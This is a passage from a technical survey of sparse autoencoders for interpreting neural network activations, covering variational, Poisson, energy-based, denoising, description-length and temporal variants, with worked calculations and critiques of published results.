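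The receptive fields of the best code have a different shape. In the two-latent example, the first latent should be active when x₁ exceeds both 0.5 and 0.75x₂ + 0.31. This region is a wedge, and a single threshold can reproduce either of its edges but not both.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the encoders on clusters of points, with each cluster representing a concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU perfectly identified a cluster that a line could separate from the others. For a cluster closer to the origin, which no line could separate, their F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) never exceeded 0.5. Another test used five clusters in 128 dimensions, which varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of directions, while the other encoders used more latents for clusters that varied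 in more directions.

They then designed an encoder called SpaDE, which measures the squared distance from the activation to each of a set of learned points. It converts these distances into latent values that are non-negative, mostly zero, and add up to one. SpaDE scored 1.0 on both two-dimensional clusters. On activations of the image model DINOv2 for ten image classes, it had the most class-specific latents, with perfect scores for a few classes such as French horns and gas pumps.

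SpaDE's latents sum to one, so they cannot be independent, and adopting SpaDE changes the prior as well as the inference method. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the geometric difference. A standard autoencoder treats concepts as directions, and its reconstructions fill an unbounded cone. If concepts are instead points, the reconstructions are weighted averages of them and stay within a bounded region.

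Hindupur and colleagues tested only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas the linear representation hypothesis describes activations as sums of several features present together. Under that hypothesis, two clusters in the same direction at different distances from the origin could be weak and strong instances of one feature, in which case a single latent should respond to both. The experiments are good evidence that ReLU and TopK encoders separate clusters poorly, but they do not test whether these encoders can recover the features in a sparse sum.

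### Encoders that output a distribution

Even a perfect code search would return only one code per activation. The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) instead outputs a distribution over codes, q(z|x), usually given by a mean and a standard deviation for each latent. Training draws a code from q, decodes it, and minimises the reconstruction error plus the KL divergence of q from the prior. With the constants included, this sum is the negative evidence lower bound (ELBO).

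Researchers tried this with sparse coding before anyone applied it to language models. In the 2018 preprint of *Sparse-Coding Variational Auto-Encoders*, Barello, Charles and Pillow kept the linear decoder and the overcomplete dictionary, used a sparse prior such as a Laplace distribution, and replaced the iterative search with a deep network that outputs q. On natural images, their method scored better on held-out data than earlier ways of fitting sparse coding. The model's weakness is that samples from a continuous q are never exactly zero, and *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding* (2022) objects that it does not explicitly learn sparse features. Jiang and de la Iglesia found that many of the dictionary's columns can also go unused.

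Tonolini, Jensen and Murray-Smith, in *Variational Sparse Coding*, replaced the continuous prior with a spike-and-slab prior. If q has the same form, its KL divergence can be written exactly. Let a be the probability under q that a latent is active, and π the corresponding probability under the prior. The divergence for one latent is

a log(a/π) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − π)) + a · KL(slab of q ‖ slab of the prior)

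With π = 1/256, a latent that is certainly off adds 0.004 nats, and one that is certainly on adds 5.55 nats plus the number needed to specify its value. The encoder can also represent uncertainty by setting a between zero and one, which neither an L0 penalty nor TopK allows.

Training is difficult because a random choice between on and off has no derivative with respect to a, so gradient descent needs a smooth substitute. *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding* argues that the substitute Tonolini and colleagues used can give poor gradient estimates. According to Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024) in *Poisson Variational Autoencoder*, Tonolini and colleagues' bound also needed an approximation for the KL term.

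### Latents that count

The model of Vafaii and colleagues avoids the choice between a continuous density and a spike by making every latent a whole number. Latent j has a Poisson prior with average rⱼ, which training learns. Given an activation, it has a Poisson posterior with average rⱼδⱼ(x), where the encoder outputs the ratio δⱼ(x). The KL term is

Σⱼ rⱼ(1 − δⱼ + δⱼ log δⱼ)

Vafaii and colleagues interpret this penalty as the metabolic energy a neuron uses to fire. For a latent with a prior average of 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 nats at a posterior average of zero, 3.6 at an average of 1, and 8.6 at an average of 2. If the prior average is 0.1, the penalty at a posterior average of 1 is only 1.4 nats, so activity is penalized less in latents that are often active. The model gives each latent its own activity level, which the standard penalties do not.

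The KL term is zero when the posterior equals the prior, though, not when the latent is silent. For a given encoder, the best rⱼ is the latent's average posterior rate over the data, so the term is zero for a latent that fires at the same high rate for every input. The KL term therefore penalizes activity mainly in latents that are usually silent.

With a linear decoder, there is a more direct source of sparsity. The variance of a Poisson variable equals its average, so sampling adds

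Σⱼ rⱼδⱼ ‖wⱼ‖²

to the expected squared error. This is an L1 penalty on the posterior averages, weighted by squared column length, and it comes from the reconstruction term instead of the prior. It also stops the columns from growing indefinitely. Doubling a column and halving the latent's average leaves the average reconstruction unchanged but doubles the added noise, so training needs no separate constraint on column length.

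On patches of natural images, a Poisson model with 512 latents and a linear encoder kept 98% of its latents in use, while otherwise similar models with Gaussian or Laplace latents kept only about 20%. The Poisson model learned small oriented patterns like those learned by sparse coding. Its codes were about as sparse as those from an iterative search, but its reconstruction error was much higher.

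To find the cause, Vafaii and colleagues kept the learned dictionary and replaced the encoder with an iterative search. The error fell almost to the level of ordinary sparse coding at similar sparsity, so the dictionary was good and the encoder was the bottleneck, even though it was a convolutional network rather than a single layer. This test isolates the amortisation gap better than the GPT-2 comparison does, because the dictionary stays the same. These experiments used images, so they do not show how well Poisson latents would describe language model activations.

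### Gaussian noise before TopK

Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the variational approach to a language model, hoping that sampling noise would push latents apart and organise the dictionary. They found worse reconstructions and many dead latents, which they attributed to the KL term pulling latents towards zero. The current version of *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, by Baker and Li, uses better controls and gives a different explanation.

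The model has a standard Gaussian prior, and its encoder outputs a mean μ for each latent. The released code fixes the posterior variance at 1, which reduces the KL term to ½‖μ‖². It also omits the sampling and passes μ directly to TopK, so the model becomes a TopK autoencoder with an L2 penalty on μ. Baker and Li confirmed this by evaluating both loss functions with identical weights. Trained models still differed until Baker and Li matched five implementation details, including the initialization of the decoder's weights. After that, their explained variance differed by only 0.0003.

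This version is not a variational model, because its reconstruction term omits the noise of variance 1 that a posterior with variance 1 requires. Without that noise, the objective is not an ELBO. In the plain TopK autoencoder, about 75% of latents were selected less than a tenth as often as the average latent, but with the L2 penalty added, almost none were. An L2 penalty is smaller when a value is spread over several latents. For example, two latents of size ½ with the same column incur half the penalty of one latent of size 1.

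Baker and Li then had the encoder output the variance and added the noise before the TopK selection. Without noise, a TopK autoencoder explained 0.900 of the variance. With sampling, it explained 0.329 at the smallest positive KL weight they tried, 0.0001, and nothing by a weight of 0.01. Removing the KL term raised the figure only to 0.351. The KL term therefore accounted for 3.9% of the loss in explained variance, and sampling for the rest.

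Noise changed which latents TopK kept. In the autoencoder without noise, the gap between the smallest selected value and the largest unselected one was typically 0.0001, while the minimum noise level the code allowed was 0.05. The next table gives results for different starting noise levels. Overlap is the number of latents selected in both of two passes over the same token, divided by the number selected in at least one.

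| Initial noise | TopK: explained variance | TopK: overlap | JumpReLU: explained variance | JumpReLU: overlap | JumpReLU: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 0.340 | 0.263 | 122 |
| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 0.635 | 0.553 | 331 |
| 0.135 | 0.611 | 0.169 | 0.707 | 0.719 | 268 |
| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.785 | 0.709 | 270 |
| none | 0.900 | 1 | 0.921 | 1 | 270 |

An overlap of 0.109 means that the two passes shared about 50 of their 256 selected latents, compared with the 32 expected from random selection. For TopK, reconstruction and overlap improve together as the noise falls. For JumpReLU, as the noise falls from 0.135 to 0.050, the overlap and the number of active latents hardly change, but explained variance rises from 0.707 to 0.785. Noise therefore also harms reconstruction in ways other than making selection unstable.

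Training also seems to have failed to learn the noise variance properly. Without a KL term, less noise can only help, and a TopK model that started at the lowest noise level explained 0.749 of the variance. The run without a KL term reached only 0.351, so a much better solution to its own objective was available. One possible reason is that TopK gives no useful gradient for choosing which latents to select.

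Sampling before TopK defines a generative model that draws 2,048 standard Gaussian values, keeps the 256 largest in absolute value, decodes them and adds noise. But this prior describes sparse features poorly. The values it keeps have absolute values above about 1.53, and half of those it discards are above 0.58. In a typical draw, the last value kept and the first one discarded differ by only about 0.002 in absolute value, so sampling from a posterior of any appreciable width will often reverse their order. Under a spike-and-slab prior, by contrast, inactive latents are exactly zero.

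The experiments test only this construction, not the variational idea in general. Its Gaussian prior does not separate active from inactive latents, and it adds noise before a hard selection. The study also covers only a one-layer language model, with a single dictionary size and an unusually dense code in which an eighth of the latents are active. Baker and Li suggest making the selection itself random, with a smooth approximation for training, or using a spike-and-slab prior. Neither has been tested in this setting, so a better-matched posterior might still help.

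### A gate computed from the activation

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of Gaussian VAEs. An ordinary VAE can switch off an unneeded latent by letting it follow the prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and giving it a decoder weight of zero. But the decoder uses the same weights for every input, so this switches the latent off even for inputs where it would have been useful.

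The alternative is to keep the latent quiet when it is not needed, which is expensive. If τ is the posterior standard deviation and μ the mean, the KL term for one latent is

−log τ + (μ² + τ² − 1)/2

For μ = 0 and τ = 0.05 this is 2.5 nats. If 64 of 16,384 latents are active and the rest have these values, the inactive latents would contribute about 41,000 nats per activation. A Gaussian VAE therefore tends to use the same set of latents for all inputs, whereas a sparse autoencoder can use different latents for different inputs.

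VAEase, the model of Lu and colleagues, gates each sampled latent zⱼ before decoding by multiplying it by 1 − τⱼ(x), where τⱼ(x) is the standard deviation that the encoder outputs. A latent that follows the prior has τⱼ = 1, so the decoder receives zero and the KL term is also zero. An active latent has a small τⱼ and passes through almost unchanged. At τⱼ = 0.05 and mean μⱼ = 1, its KL term is 3.0 nats. Most of this is a fixed amount for being active and the rest grows with μⱼ², so the KL term behaves like an L0 penalty combined with an L2 penalty.

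Lu and colleagues consider data that lie on several smooth surfaces, possibly of different dimensions. They prove that as the decoder's noise variance goes to zero, the best VAEase solution reconstructs the data perfectly, and for almost every point the number of active latents equals the dimension of the surface that contains it. For some such datasets, the best ordinary VAE activates the wrong number of latents. They also show that in a simplified case with a known orthogonal dictionary and a single data point, the VAEase loss always has one minimum, while the loss of a sparse autoencoder with a common penalty can have 2ᵈ minima.

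The main theorem assumes that the number of latents is at least the sum of the dimensions of all the surfaces. Sparse sums of features violate this assumption because the same features appear in many combinations. For example, if any two of three features can occur together, the data lie on three planes whose dimensions add up to six, but a dictionary needs only three latents. The theorem therefore covers data that fall into a limited number of separate groups, and its guarantee does not extend to data described by the linear representation hypothesis.

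On three linear subspaces of four dimensions each, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents. The ordinary VAE used 13 for every subspace, close to the subspaces' combined 12 dimensions, as the argument about fixed sets predicts. Lu and colleagues also trained on about two million 512-dimensional activations from a Pythia language model.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
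| L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| TopK | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had the lowest error and the fewest active latents, both here and on text embeddings of restaurant and business reviews. Its result on language model activations is the best for a sampled encoder among these studies, which makes it unlikely that sampling itself caused the TopK version to fail. However, the counts of active latents are not fully comparable. TopK sets all but 30 latents to exactly zero, whereas Lu and colleagues use a threshold to classify VAEase latents as active or inactive, and latents below it can still contribute to the reconstruction. They did not examine whether the latents were interpretable.

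The gate also complicates the probabilistic interpretation. An ordinary likelihood p(x|z) depends only on the latents, but the VAEase decoder also depends on τ(x), which the encoder computes from the activation the decoder is supposed to generate. Someone drawing a sample would have the latents but no activation from which to compute the gate.

The expression that replaces the likelihood need not be a probability density. Suppose there is one latent with value 1, one-dimensional activations, a decoder column equal to 1 and noise with standard deviation 0.1. If the encoder outputs τ(x) = 1 − x for activations between 0 and 1, the gate equals x and so does the decoder's mean. The Gaussian density is then 3.99 throughout the interval, so its integral over that interval alone is about 4, but a probability density can integrate to at most 1. The loss therefore does not bound log p(x) for any model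 that these terms define, and comparing it with the ELBO of another autoencoder would be misleading.

Lu and colleagues say that they are repurposing parts of a VAE for sparse autoencoding and that they do not aim to build a generative model. One could recover a generative model by treating the gate as an additional latent with its own prior, so that one could sample the gate without an activation. The bound would then need another KL term for the information the gate carries. If the gate were binary, the result would be a spike-and-slab model, and training it would again require gradients through a random choice between on and off.

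## Energy, denoising and description length as other justifications

Researchers have also connected autoencoders to the distribution of their data without starting from a prior over latents. Some have looked only at the reconstruction, and others have counted the bits needed to transmit an activation.

### Reconstruction error as an energy

An energy-based model gives every vector x a number, its energy E(x), and defines the density as

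p(x) = exp(−E(x)/2σ²) / Z

The partition function Z is the integral of the numerator over all vectors. *A Unified Energy-Based Framework for Unsupervised Learning* (Ranzato, Boureau and colleagues, 2007) applied this formulation to autoencoders, with the squared reconstruction error as the energy, so an activation that the autoencoder reconstructs well counts as probable.

Fitting such a model by maximum likelihood means minimising the average of E(x)/2σ² over the data plus log Z. Minimising the first term lowers the energy of the training activations, while minimising the second raises the energy everywhere else, because Z is large when many vectors have low energy. Autoencoder training minimises only the first term, which is smallest for an autoencoder that copies every vector perfectly. Such an autoencoder would have zero energy everywhere, so it would not distinguish activations from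 other vectors. Ranzato and colleagues got nearly this result when they trained an autoencoder with 20 code units on points along a spiral in the plane.

They solve this by limiting how much information the code can carry. If only a small set of vectors can be reconstructed accurately, training has to place that set near the data, and the energy elsewhere stays high without a separate term to raise it. Sparse coding works this way, as does k-means clustering, which represents each point by the nearest of a few prototypes. With 20 sparse units carrying an average of 0.14 bits each, the low-energy region formed a groove along the spiral.

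Today's sparse autoencoders have limited codes in this sense. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses the example of an open-source autoencoder for GPT-2 that has 25,000 latents, about 65 of them active, and leaves 7% of the variance of 768-dimensional activations unexplained. There are about 10¹⁹⁵ possible supports, or sets of active latents, of that size. Adding up the chance that each one fits a random vector well shows that even the best support would almost always leave at least 20% of the vector's squared length unexplained, whatever the decoder's columns are, and a real encoder would leave more.

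Z can still vary when the code is limited. For K-means with widely separated prototypes, Z is nearly the same wherever the prototypes are, so omitting it is harmless. For an autoencoder, Z depends on the angles between the decoder's columns. With both latents available, the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) perfectly reconstruct every vector in a 53° wedge, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) do so in a 90° wedge. If all the activations lie in the narrower wedge, both dictionaries have zero error. But if the model is restricted to a large disc, the first dictionary gives each activation a log density about 0.53 nats higher, because it spreads its probability over a smaller area.

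Without the disc, Z would be infinite, because the wedges have zero energy and extend forever. TopK has this problem, and an L0 penalty does not fix it. Adding an L1 penalty to the energy makes Z finite, because the energy then grows with distance from the origin. But with the best code for each activation, this energy is the MAP objective. For two columns and little noise, log Z is a constant plus log|det W|, the volume term that MAP training omits.

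Restoring log Z would have its own drawback, because an energy model could then fit the data well and still be a poor autoencoder. Ranzato and colleagues point out that the likelihood depends only on differences in energy, so raising the reconstruction error of every vector by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged.

### What removing noise teaches an autoencoder

A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input, x plus Gaussian noise of variance η² in each dimension, and learns to output the clean x. Vincent connected this task to density estimation in 2011. As *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) recounts, he showed that for some of these autoencoders the squared error is a form of score matching, a method that fits the gradient of the log density (the score) instead of the density itself. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders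 Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, removed the restriction to particular architectures. They proved that the best reconstruction function r satisfies

r(x) = x + η² ∇log p(x) + terms smaller than η²

Dividing r(x) − x by η² therefore gives the score. For example, if x has a standard normal distribution and η = 0.1, the best reconstruction is r(x) = x/1.01. At x = 2, the estimated score is −1.98 and the true score is −2. The correction points towards denser regions because a noisy point is more likely to have started there.

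The theorem requires small noise, enough data and a reconstruction function flexible enough to reach the optimum. Penalising the derivatives of r with weight η² instead of adding noise gives the same formula. Without noise or a penalty, the best unrestricted reconstruction is r(x) = x, so the difference r(x) − x, which should indicate the score, is zero everywhere.

A sparse autoencoder trained without added noise leaves a residual, but this comes from its restricted code and its penalty. The L1 penalty is a counterexample to Alain and Bengio's belief that their analysis would hold for regularised autoencoders in general. Suppose activations are spread uniformly between 1 and 2, so the true score inside that interval is zero. For any λ below 2, an L1 autoencoder with one latent, a unit column and no offset subtracts λ/2 from every activation, so r(x) − x is −λ/2 throughout. The residual would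 be the same for any other distribution on that interval, because it reflects the exponential prior implied by the penalty rather than the data.

Score matching also works without noise if the penalty has the right form. Swersky, Ranzato and colleagues, in *On Autoencoders and Score Matching for Energy Based Models*, show that for energy-based models with Gaussian conditional distributions it amounts to training an autoencoder with a particular regulariser. One can derive a version for sparse autoencoders by using (r(x) − x)/σ² as the estimated score. Up to constants, the score matching objective is then the average of

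‖x − r(x)‖² + 2σ² tr(∂r/∂x)

With a ReLU encoder, the trace is the sum of vⱼᵀwⱼ over the active latents, where vⱼ is the encoder's weight vector for latent j. If the encoder uses the decoder's unit-norm columns as its weight vectors, each active latent adds exactly 1, and the regulariser becomes an L0 penalty with λ = 2σ².

This resembles the JumpReLU loss but does not justify it. JumpReLU autoencoders learn separate encoder weights, and their reconstructions jump at each threshold, which adds a term that the loss lacks. Overlapping columns can also produce an estimated score that no normalisable density has. For example, if the encoder and decoder share the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the estimated score along the direction halfway between them eventually points away from the origin and grows with distance.

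With denoising, a low reconstruction error also doesn't always mean a high density, because the score is zero at the minima between the density's peaks as well as at the peaks, as *Representation Learning* notes. Suppose the data form two clusters centred on −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 0.3. At the midpoint, the density is less than 1% of its peak value. K-means with one prototype per cluster has its largest error between the clusters at this point, while an ideal denoising autoencoder has zero error. Alain and Bengio found such low-error regions between the arms of a spiral and concluded that reconstruction error is not an energy for these autoencoders. To use the score of real activations, one has to train on noisy inputs, as people who build diffusion models of activations do.

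### Bits-back coding

Description length needs fewer assumptions, because any encoder and decoder can be used to transmit data. *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* (Hinton and Zemel, 1993) describes a sender who transmits a code and then the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The receiver decodes the code, adds the difference and recovers the activation to a precision agreed in advance. An event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to transmit, so sending activation x with code z takes −log₂ p(z) − log₂ p(x|z) bits, plus a constant for the rounding of x. The decoder also has to be sent once, but its share of the total becomes negligible with enough data.

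Using more bits for the code can reduce the number needed for the error. On pictures of simple curves, a network that selected one unit from each of four groups of six needed about 7 bits for the code and 18 for the error. A network that selected one unit from a single group of 24 needed about 4 bits for the code and 36 for the error.

Always sending the code that gives the shortest total description wastes bits when several codes would do, and bits-back coding recovers them. Suppose two codes for x both lead to a total of 10 bits. The sender can let the next bit of some unrelated random message decide between them. Once the receiver has recovered x, she can work out that the two codes were equally good and read the bit from the one chosen. The 10 bits have then also delivered one bit of the other message, so x effectively took 9 bits.

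The two-latent model shows the general case. For x = (2, 0.8), the code (2, 0) gives the shortest description, at 6.05 bits. If the sender instead draws the code from the posterior, the average length rises to 6.66 bits, but the choice of code carries 1.39 bits of the other message. The net length is 5.27 bits, which is exactly −log₂ p(x).

Townsend, Bird and Barber (2019) explain in *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* that the net message length with an approximate posterior q is the negative ELBO. They implemented bits back coding and compressed images of handwritten digits to 1.41 bits per pixel, compared with a negative ELBO of 1.39 for their variational autoencoder. If there is only one item to send and no other message, the sender recovers no bits and the message length is −log p(x, z), which the MAP code minimises. *Lossless compression with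 state space models using bits back coding* (2021) describes the waste in this case as sending z twice, since the receiver could have computed it from x.

### The precision of a latent

A real-valued latent z would take infinitely many bits to send exactly, so the sender has to round it to a grid of some spacing s. The rounded value takes −log(p(z)s) nats to send, and each extra decimal digit adds 2.30 nats. Coarser rounding takes fewer nats but is less accurate.

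Rounding to a grid with spacing s adds −log s to the description length and s²/12 to the squared error, the same amounts as a box posterior q of width s. The best grid spacing is therefore the best box width, and any finer rounding uses bits on digits that the noise makes useless.

In bits-back coding, making the grid ten times finer adds 2.30 nats to the code for the latent, but choosing among ten times as many values also encodes 2.30 more nats of a second message. Townsend and colleagues show that the spacing cancels once it is fine enough, so the net code length depends on the width of q but not on the spacing.

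Precision also matters when the L1 norm is used as a code length. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses it this way, as does *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026), which adds a penalty for every dictionary column in use. Under an exponential prior with rate β, encoding a latent of size z to precision s takes βz − log(βs) nats. The L1 norm leaves out the −log(βs) term, which every latent adds even when it is zero.

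### Choosing an autoencoder by description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to choose between trained autoencoders. Among those whose error is below a tolerance ε, they prefer the one with the shortest codes, which they call the MDL-SAE (for minimal description length). If each active value takes B bits, a simple upper limit on the length is

L0 × (B + log₂ m)

where log₂ m bits identify each active latent. This is a prior in another form, because a code of length ℓ corresponds to a probability of 2^(−ℓ). With a fixed L0, the formula makes every support equally probable and every value equally probable within its range, as the TopK prior does.

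They apply the formula to GPT-2 with B = 7:

| What the sender transmits | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 65 active latents out of 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| The 768 activation values | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One latent for each possible 128-token sequence | 7 + 128 × 15.6 | 2,006 |

The paper reports 13,993 bits for the last row because it multiplies the 7 bits by the 1,999 bits that identify the latent. Adding them instead gives 2,006 bits. The ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest code, but the extremely sparse one's code is 1.4 times as long, not 10 times.

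The first row also omits the reconstruction error, and they acknowledge that comparing a lossy code with lossless ones is slightly unfair. We can estimate how much this matters by assuming that the variance is spread evenly over the 768 dimensions and that the sender uses a Gaussian code for each coordinate. Reducing the variance to 7% of its original value then saves 1.92 bits per coordinate, or 1,473 bits in total. The latents take 1,405 bits, so the complete description is only about 70 bits shorter than one without an autoencoder. Ignoring the order in which the sender lists the active latents would save another 302 bits. Under these assumptions, the autoencoder does compress the activations, but by much less than it appears from the table.

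Ayonrinde and colleagues trained BatchTopK autoencoders of different widths on handwritten digits, all to a mean squared error of 0.0150. They reduced the precision of the latents until the error began to rise, at roughly 5 bits per value, and then added up the entropy of each latent to get the description length. In very wide, sparse autoencoders, the latents resembled whole digits, and it took many bits to identify the active ones. Narrow, dense autoencoders had latents for small fragments and needed many bits for their values. The description was shortest between these extremes, where the latents resembled pen strokes. Choosing the shortest description therefore rules out the infinitely wide autoencoder that Gao and colleagues warned about, but this method requires training many autoencoders and cannot compare two with different errors.

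*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits needed for the support (which latents are active), the latent values, the residual and the dictionary. It compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that switch latents on in blocks. On activations of the image model DINOv3, the block versions gave shorter descriptions at the same distortion, and blocks of two to four latents worked best. One reason is that identifying a block takes fewer bits than identifying each of its latents separately. Identifying one of 4,096 blocks of four takes 12 bits, while identifying four separate latents among 16,384 takes up to 56.

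A short description can still mix unrelated concepts. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, measure the length of a code by its number of active latents. In a toy model with perpendicular concept directions, they prove that if the best autoencoder with a given number of active latents mixes concepts, any autoencoder that keeps them separate needs more active latents to reconstruct at least as well. Mixing is advantageous when concepts often occur together.

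Ayonrinde and colleagues found a similar effect when counting bits. Suppose that concepts A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. One dictionary has a latent for each concept, and another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The three-latent dictionary always has fewer active latents on average. If A and B are independent, it needs 0.95 bits per token, slightly more than the 0.94 needed with two latents. If A and B occur together on 5% of tokens, the three-latent dictionary needs only 0.86 bits, while the two-latent dictionary still needs 0.94. The three-latent dictionary is better in this case because the sender encodes each latent separately. A code that took the correlation into account would need 0.85 bits with either dictionary.

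## Dependence between latents and between tokens

The three-latent dictionary at the end of the last section gave shorter codes only because the sender encoded correlated concepts as if they were independent. Standard sparsity penalties assume independence on a much larger scale. Write zₜⱼ for latent j at token t, and suppose that the penalty is a sum of terms φ(zₜⱼ). The corresponding prior is

p(Z) ∝ exp(−Σₜ Σⱼ φ(zₜⱼ)/2σ²) = Πₜ Πⱼ exp(−φ(zₜⱼ)/2σ²)

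Under a density that factorises in this way, every latent at every token is independent of all the others. The L1 and L0 penalties both have this form. TopK makes the latents at one token depend on each other, because exactly k of them must be active, but it adds no dependence between tokens.

Lubana and colleagues state as a proposition that, under the MAP reading, the codes at successive tokens are independent draws from one distribution. They include BatchTopK by replacing its constraint, which fixes the total number of active latents in a batch, with a Lagrange multiplier. Strictly, that constraint gives the counts at any two tokens in a batch of n a correlation of −1/(n − 1), which is negligible when the batch is large. It follows from the proposition that the number of active latents has the same distribution at every position in a text. The number can vary from token to token (except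 under TopK), but it cannot tend to grow as the text goes on.

### Successive tokens in a text

To test these assumptions, Lubana and colleagues measured activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on a large mixed-text dataset. They took the activations at a given position t in many texts, scaled each activation x to length one, and averaged xxᵀ to get the matrix Cₜ. Their measure of intrinsic dimension is 1/tr(Cₜ²), which equals k if the activations are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. This measure rose steadily with position in both models, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the tokens within each text.

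This is good evidence against identical distributions. If the codes had the same distribution at every position, so would the activations, and Cₜ could not change. But the intrinsic dimension measures variety across texts, not the number of latents active on a token, so its rise does not imply that later tokens need more concepts to explain them, as Lubana and colleagues conclude. Suppose that every activation has exactly one active latent, drawn from 100 equally likely latents at position 20 and from 400 at position 500. With perpendicular columns, the intrinsic dimension rises from 100 to 400 while L0 stays at one.

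A second measurement projects each activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it. With 500 tokens of context, this projection explained up to 80% of the variance. The control used random directions, which is lenient. If most of the variance lies in a few hundred directions, activations from 500 tokens of unrelated text would span most of them and also explain much of the variance. The 80% is therefore partly a result of the overall shape of the activations. Using activations from other texts as the control would isolate the contribution of context.

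### An autoencoder with a predictable part

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, which they call a Temporal SAE in the conference version of their paper. It splits the code into a predictable part and a novel part that share a dictionary:

xₜ ≈ W(zₚ,ₜ + zₙ,ₜ)

An attention layer produces the predictable part zₚ from a weighted average of earlier tokens. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes the novel part zₙ from the remainder, xₜ − Wzₚ,ₜ. Only the novel part has to be sparse. The independence assumption now also applies only to this part, so the complete codes can be correlated over time. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that even the novel parts may not be independent.

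They trained this model and three standard ones on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the normalised squared error.

| Method | Stories | Web pages | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| TopK | 0.155 | 0.144 | 0.154 |
| BatchTopK | 0.152 | 0.139 | 0.149 |
| Predictable part only | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Temporal SAE | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.152 |

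The Temporal SAE is about as accurate as BatchTopK, but it has more freedom because its predictable part can use any number of latents. In one trained model, about 2,000 dictionary columns contributed to the predictable code and about 8,000 mainly to the novel one. The predictable codes still varied in few directions, with an effective rank of 20 to 30, compared with about 400 for the novel codes.

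The predictable part supplies 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's norm, and Lubana and colleagues relate this to the 80% of variance that context explains. But on its own the predictable part explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, whereas the novel part explains 64% to 66%. A large component that hardly varies adds to the norm but adds little to the variance, so the two figures of about 80% probably measure different things.

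The behavioural tests measure what each code represents. One test split the activations over a story into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing one. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, while the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Standard autoencoders scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow half and 0.54 with the fast half. In 50 stories written by GPT-5, predictable codes were much more similar within an event than between events. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb, the predictable code grouped the words according to the correct reading, while standard latents reflected the misleading one.

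A weighted average of past tokens changes slowly whatever the network represents, so tests of smoothness favour the Temporal SAE by design. A running average of ordinary latents would also be smooth. Interventions are a more informative test. Lubana and colleagues gave the network a random walk on a 3-by-3 grid of unrelated words, which lets it learn which words are neighbours. They then edited the code at the last token so that the network would predict the next word as if the walk were at a different place on the grid. Editing the predictable code changed the predictions as intended for only four of the nine words, but editing standard latents essentially never worked. This suggests that the predictable code contains some information that the network uses.

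The Temporal SAE is also not yet a generative model of text. Its attention layer uses xₜ itself to weight the earlier tokens, so the "predictable" part depends on the activation it is supposed to predict. VAEase's gate has the same problem. Computing the weights from earlier tokens alone would solve it in the Temporal SAE, but would probably increase the error.

Training does not guarantee the intended split. The predictable and novel parts compete to explain the activation, and in Llama the novel part often dominated until Lubana and colleagues switched it from TopK to BatchTopK. At a deeper layer of Llama, the predictable part never dominated. They suggest that deep layers discard context no longer needed to predict the next word, in which case independence might be a better assumption there.

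### Neighbouring patches of an image

For images, Mencattini and colleagues express the independence assumption as an invariance. Shuffling the patches of an image and their codes in the same way does not change the loss of a standard autoencoder. The loss therefore cannot favour a latent that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces of it.

Their measurements on the image model DINOv2 used a stricter control than the random directions in the text experiment. They tested whether a patch's neighbours explain its activation better than the same number of randomly chosen patches from the same image. The neighbours did, so position matters beyond the content that the whole image shares.

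They then write each patch's code as a smooth part sᵢ plus an "innovation" rᵢ, and give the two parts a joint prior:

p(S, R) ∝ exp{−λ_S‖S‖₁ − λ_R‖R‖₁ − (μ/2)[κ‖R‖² + Σ wᵢⱼ(‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² − ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²)]}

The sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches, with weights wᵢⱼ. The distribution is a Markov random field, meaning that each patch depends directly only on its neighbours. It makes the smooth codes of neighbouring patches similar and their innovations different. The constant κ, the largest eigenvalue of the grid's Laplacian matrix, keeps the innovations from growing without limit. When μ = 0, the patches are independent again.

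With Gaussian noise, and with σ² absorbed into the weights, the most probable codes minimise

½ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − W(sᵢ + rᵢ)‖² + λ_S‖S‖₁ + λ_R‖R‖₁ + (μ/2)[κ‖R‖² + Σ wᵢⱼ(‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² − ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²)]

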